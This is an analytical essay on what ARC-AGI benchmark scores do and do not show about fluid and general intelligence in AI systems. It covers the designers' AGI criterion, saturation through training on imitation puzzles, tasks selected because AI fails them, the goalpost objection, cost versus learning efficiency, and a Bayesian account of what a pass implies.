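| Fluid intelligence | General intelligence | The system also has the other abilities that general intelligence requires, such as choosing goals and learning over long periods |

In the two-by-two task, where the colour of the one coloured cell fills the grid, a system that returns four green cells may have used a shortcut or recognised a familiar type of puzzle instead of inferring the rule. Even if it inferred the rule, it might be unable to work out a shop's discount policy from three receipts. If it could do that too, it might never think to look for the policy unless someone asked.

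ARC's designers describe their tests as limited measures of intelligence. ARC Prize's leaderboard page says that ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 measure "passive fluid intelligence", as opposed to the exploration that ARC-AGI-3's games require. In Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, Chollet says that even the games call for the ingredients of human intelligence only on a very small scale. He would not call even a near-perfect score on them human-level, because a game takes five or ten minutes of learning, while a person learns for decades. The same caution applies to ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles also take minutes and involve no exploration.

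Case and Danger take a much lower score, AlexNot's 13.33%, as evidence that a program without neural networks can show a non-trivial amount of fluid intelligence. Some of that intelligence may belong to the people who wrote AlexNot's pattern-matchers. But Case and Danger also built a version that rediscovers known differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements. Success in a second, very different domain is the kind of evidence needed to support their inference, although people adapted the program to that domain.

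### The designers' position

The Foundation has become more modest about what its puzzles measure. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) called generalisation on novel tasks "the essence of intelligence". In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues called it "a core aspect of intelligence", which allows for other aspects that the puzzles don't test.

The designers have consistently declined to treat a high score as proof of AGI. When o3-preview did well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's report that the benchmark was "not an acid test for AGI". He proposed instead that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A month later, in a foreword published by ARC Prize (2025), Knoop and Chollet said that future versions would focus on shrinking this gap towards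 zero. The January 2026 report repeated the criterion and concluded that nobody had achieved AGI. After GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect run on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, ARC Prize spoke of meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not claim that the model was AGI.

No score can show that Chollet's criterion has been met, because the criterion covers every task that anyone could create. The best possible evidence would be a long search by capable designers that found no counterexample.

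The criterion may also be too strict. In the July 2026 essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto mentions a memory game with disappearing numbers at which chimpanzees beat people. A test made of such games would be easy for chimpanzees and hard for people, but nobody would conclude that people lack general intelligence. An AI system could likewise have a few odd weaknesses and still be as broadly capable as a person.

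People who define AGI differently will draw different conclusions from the same score. The Foundation defines it as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Alberto complains that AI companies prefer economic definitions, such as doing 80% of an average office worker's job, and notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that AGI already exists. An ARC score has little bearing on whether a system meets the economic definition, since it might do most office work without being quick to learn anything new.

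### Reasoning and knowledge coverage

In their report on 2025, Chollet and colleagues argue that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, is still tied to what the models know. They say models are therefore reliable only in fields that their training covered well and where they can check their answers.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could create such coverage for ARC puzzles:

1. The developer asks a model to invent more puzzles of the same kind.
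2. The model tries to solve them.
3. A program checks the solutions.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones, then starts again.

The process can produce millions of puzzles. With enough of them, most hidden tasks will resemble something the model has practised, leaving it little to work out. The Foundation believes that this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Summify's summary of a 2026 interview with Chollet also attributes the saturation of ARC-AGI-2 to such training loops. The published evidence is that Gemini used ARC's colour names, which doesn't show that anyone trained Gemini on millions of imitation puzzles.

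The contrast with people is also open to question, because people use what they know too. The Fast Company interviewer suggested approaching an unfamiliar game by thinking of similar situations. Chollet replied that models hold more knowledge than any person but are poor at recombining it to understand something new. On that view, models are weak at using their knowledge, and better training might fix that weakness without covering every field.

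AI made large advances in mathematics after the report appeared. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues had written that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" belonged to science fiction. By December, Faisal reports, the Foundation was citing AI-produced proofs on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis. It described these as signs that AI could work exhaustively through open problems once someone had formalised them. These results fit the Foundation's theory because mathematics has a vast literature and computers can check its proofs.

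However, the theory can accommodate almost any result, because outsiders don't know what the leading models trained on. A defender can explain any success or failure by how well the training data covered the problem. Testing the theory would need a model whose training data researchers can inspect, and problems unlike anything in those data.

### Tasks chosen because AI fails them

A benchmark made of tasks that are hard for AI will produce low scores at first, however capable AI is in general. Suppose people can solve 1,000 tasks, and two AI systems can each solve 800 of them, but not the same 800. A designer builds a test from the 200 tasks that the first system fails. People score 100% and the first system scores 0%, although it can solve four-fifths of the tasks that people can. If the second system's failures are unrelated to the first's, it scores about 80% and looks like a huge advance,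 although it is no better overall.

The effect on ARC-AGI-2 was probably weaker, since its designers don't report filtering tasks against reasoning models in this way. Some of the later rise in scores could still have come from new models having different weaknesses.

When it launched the benchmark, ARC Prize (2025) defended the approach by arguing that other tests require superhuman skill or specialised knowledge, while tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI reveal gaps that don't close just because models get bigger. This is a good reason to build such a test as a research tool. A low score shows that a gap exists, but the gap may be much smaller on problems that weren't chosen for being hard for AI.

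### The goalpost objection

After GPT-5.6 had passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, Alberto wondered whether ARC-AGI-4 would bring scores back down to almost zero, and how many more versions anyone could make. These questions lead to the common complaint that designers of AI tests change the standard whenever a machine is about to meet it.

*ARC-AGI-3* accepts the description, calling the gap between AI and human-level intelligence "definitionally a moving target" that requires new versions as AI improves. Before ARC-AGI-2 came out, the Foundation had already said that a high score would not amount to AGI, and its work on ARC-AGI-2 began years before o3-preview did well on the first version. It is therefore unfair to complain that the Foundation changed its mind. But because it put "AGI" in its benchmark's name and claims to measure the essence of intelligence, it shares the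 blame with readers who expected a high score to settle the matter.

Successive versions also provide evidence, because the designers' criterion predicts that gaps will become harder to find as AI approaches AGI. The table shows how long it took for a system to score about 85% on each version's semi-private set.

| Version | Released | First score of about 85% or more | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
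| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 87.5%, December 2024 | About 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 84.6%, February 2026 | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 99.9%, September 2026, with a provider adapter | Under 6 months |

The shrinking times suggest that lasting tests of this kind are getting harder to design. But companies also paid far more attention to the later versions, which would shorten the times even if the remaining gaps were just as large.

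The Foundation can best answer the complaint by predicting what AI will be unable to do. It did this with ARC-AGI-3, when it predicted that models would need many more actions than people, even in games the models could finish. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize reported that its prediction had been wrong.

A reader's comment below Alberto's essay compares the benchmark to Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which tests can refute a theory but never prove it. In the commenter's view, ARC exists to refute claims that a model has human-level intelligence, and even a score of 100% would not prove such a claim. This explains why the designers keep making new versions. The argument goes too far if it means that passing a test is no evidence of intelligence, because a model that passes several varied tests has had more chances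 to fail.

### ARC-AGI-4

The Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, the test will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. ARC Prize had said in September that it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.

Invention is harder to score than ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles. Each puzzle has one correct output that a computer can check, but a new idea has no answer key, and judges may disagree about whether it is new or good. Most people also seldom invent anything important. The earlier versions were meant to reveal things that people do easily and AI can't, and a low AI score will no longer do that if ordinary people find the new tasks hard too. Small inventions, such as a new use for a familiar tool, might avoid this problem.

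Chollet doesn't expect the fourth version to be the last. According to Summify, he predicts AGI by 2030, at around the time of ARC-AGI-6.

### A narrow sample of reasoning

ARC-AGI-2 tests one kind of reasoning in one format. The solver has complete and accurate information, no time pressure and a problem that someone has already defined. Alberto contrasts this with a driver on a dark, snowy road in Ontario who sees a large shape ahead that might be a tree or a moose. The driver has to brake or steer round it without knowing which it is, and a wrong decision has consequences.

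The designers kept the format narrow so that language and facts about the world would not affect the results. ARC Prize concedes that even ARC-AGI-3 has "a tightly bounded scope and format" and lacks the open-endedness of the real world. The narrow format makes high scores harder to interpret than low ones, because a clear failure at something ordinary people can do shows that a system falls short of general human ability, but a system could succeed on any one test and still lack that ability.

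After the o3-preview result, Melanie Mitchell suggested that researchers check whether the same systems can solve variants of particular tasks, and whether they can reason with the same concepts in domains other than ARC, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*. Her group later did the first kind of check by replacing the digits in the puzzles given to GPT-5.2 with symbols. The second kind would be more informative about fluid intelligence. For example, a puzzle about containment could become a question about which committees report to which others.

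### Dollars and learning

On its leaderboard page, ARC Prize calls the relationship between cost and performance "a key measure of efficiency". Cost figures show which systems succeed by using enormous amounts of computation, but Chollet's definition of intelligence concerns how efficiently a system learns, which is different from how cheaply it runs.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how far the two measures can differ. The table uses its run at the max setting with the provider adapter. That run cost $17,332 for 55 games.

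| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per level | 51.7% fewer than the baseline, on average | Median of those who finished the level |
| Price per game attempted | About $315 | $12.78, before bonuses |
| Electricity equivalent of brain energy per game | Does not apply | 0.067 cents |

Measured by actions, Astra learned the games more efficiently than people. Measured by price, it was about 25 times less efficient.

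Counting actions also has a weakness, because *ARC-AGI-3* counts only moves that change the game, so a model can consider thousands of plans between moves without penalty. The count measures how much experience a player needs within a game, but not how much computation or earlier training it used.

A cheaper system on ARC-AGI-2 may have more of the answer built in, as AlexNot does with its pattern-matchers. It doesn't learn from less evidence in the task, because every solver receives the same few demonstration pairs.

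### Pretraining and experience

An ARC score does not reflect what a system learned before the test. ARC Prize warns that unlimited training data let developers "buy" skill, which hides how well a system generalises. Mitchell raised a similar objection to o3-preview, which OpenAI had trained on ARC tasks. She wrote that a solver "should not need much specific 'training'" on the domain or on individual tasks.

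According to AI Engineer's notes on a 2025 talk, Greg Kamradt of the Foundation applied this reasoning to Pokémon games as a test, arguing that they can't cleanly separate learning from recall because models' training data includes text about Pokémon. By 2026, ARC-AGI-2 had much the same problem, because developers could train models on its public tasks and on imitations of them.

One reply is that human scores don't account for past experience either, and an adult tester has decades of it with objects, patterns and puzzles. The comparison is fair for general experience but less fair for practice on ARC-like puzzles, which the Foundation's testers mostly lacked and the models may have had in vast quantities.

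A second reply is that customers care about what a model can do and have no reason to care how it learned. This is reasonable for anyone choosing a product, and the skill is real however the model acquired it. But anyone who wants to predict how the model will handle a problem that no developer prepared it for needs to know how much it was prepared for the test.

The Foundation accepts the objection. In *ARC-AGI-3*, it compares the ideal test subject to a person who walks into its testing centre for the first time, and it wants its official leaderboard to feature systems that had no special preparation. It cannot check what companies trained on, so it also tries to make preparation less useful. Most of ARC-AGI-3's games are hidden, while most of ARC-AGI-2's tasks are public, and the designers deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones. Companies can still invent their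 own games to train on. Only researchers who control a system's entire training can account for its experience, as Vakde did with the small network that scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

### What o3's 3% supported in 2025

In spring 2025, an online forum user cited ARC-AGI-2 scores to argue that AGI was not close. The user compared the 3% scored by OpenAI's o3 with the 60% scored by ordinary people, and concluded that the best models fell far short of human-level general intelligence. The user acknowledged that a high score would not have shown that o3 was AGI, but argued that its low score ruled this out. The user also saw no reason to expect progress fast enough to reach AGI within five years.

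The score did support that last point, which mattered because the economist Tyler Cowen had just called o3 AGI. o3's true success rate could have been as high as 8%, allowing for sampling error, but that is still far below the average person's. A poor test set-up is unlikely to explain the low score, though OpenAI found that one had lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-2 doesn't depend on memory between requests, and o3 later reached only 6.5% at its high setting. In early 2025, o3 was much worse than an ordinary person at working out interacting rules from a few grids, an ability that AGI would need.

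The results don't justify the description "far less than human-level". Because of how the designers had chosen the tasks, the gap between 3% and 60% did not measure the gap between o3 and people in general.

The forecast needed different evidence, because a single score doesn't show how fast models are improving. The record at the time was mixed. Chollet and colleagues noted that scores on ARC-AGI-1 had risen slowly for years while language models grew enormously, but scores had then jumped with o3-preview.

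About ten months after the post, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. The five-year forecast runs until 2030 and could still prove correct. But the author had based it partly on slow progress in closing such gaps, and scores then rose very quickly on ARC-AGI-2, the test the author had recommended as the best available measure of progress towards AGI.

### From 91% to general intelligence

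The opposite inference, from a high score to general intelligence, has problems at each of the three steps. Chen's program scored 91.25% offline on private tasks, so it very probably worked out most of the answers. How new the rules were to the program depends on what its developers had practised on and what their base model, if they used one, had been trained on.

The next step requires success on other kinds of problem, and Frieder gives some evidence from a similar system. The same open model that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard also scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's, so its abilities were useful well beyond static grids. But the team built separate software for each contest. In ARC-AGI-3's games, its agents test ideas with short batches of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. People designed that method for the agents, whereas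 a human tester has to find one unaided.

How much a pass reveals also depends on how many systems could pass without general intelligence. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before the test, that a system is AGI, and that a true AGI would pass 95% of the time. The numbers are invented, but Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives these results:

| Chance that a system without general intelligence passes | Probability of AGI after a pass | Probability of AGI after a failure |
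|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 17% | 1.1% |

When hardly any narrow system can pass a benchmark, a pass is strong evidence of AGI. Once half of them can, a pass barely raises the probability of AGI, while a failure remains strong evidence against it. Training on ARC-like puzzles moves a benchmark from the first case towards the second.

GPT-5.6's results in July 2026 showed that a system can pass ARC-AGI-2 without general intelligence. It did slightly better than Chen's program on that test but badly on ARC-AGI-3's games, and a lack of memory explains only part of the poor result. GPT-6.2 did very well on both tests, so judging whether it is generally intelligent requires other evidence, such as how it handles long projects, vague goals and work that nobody has set up for it.
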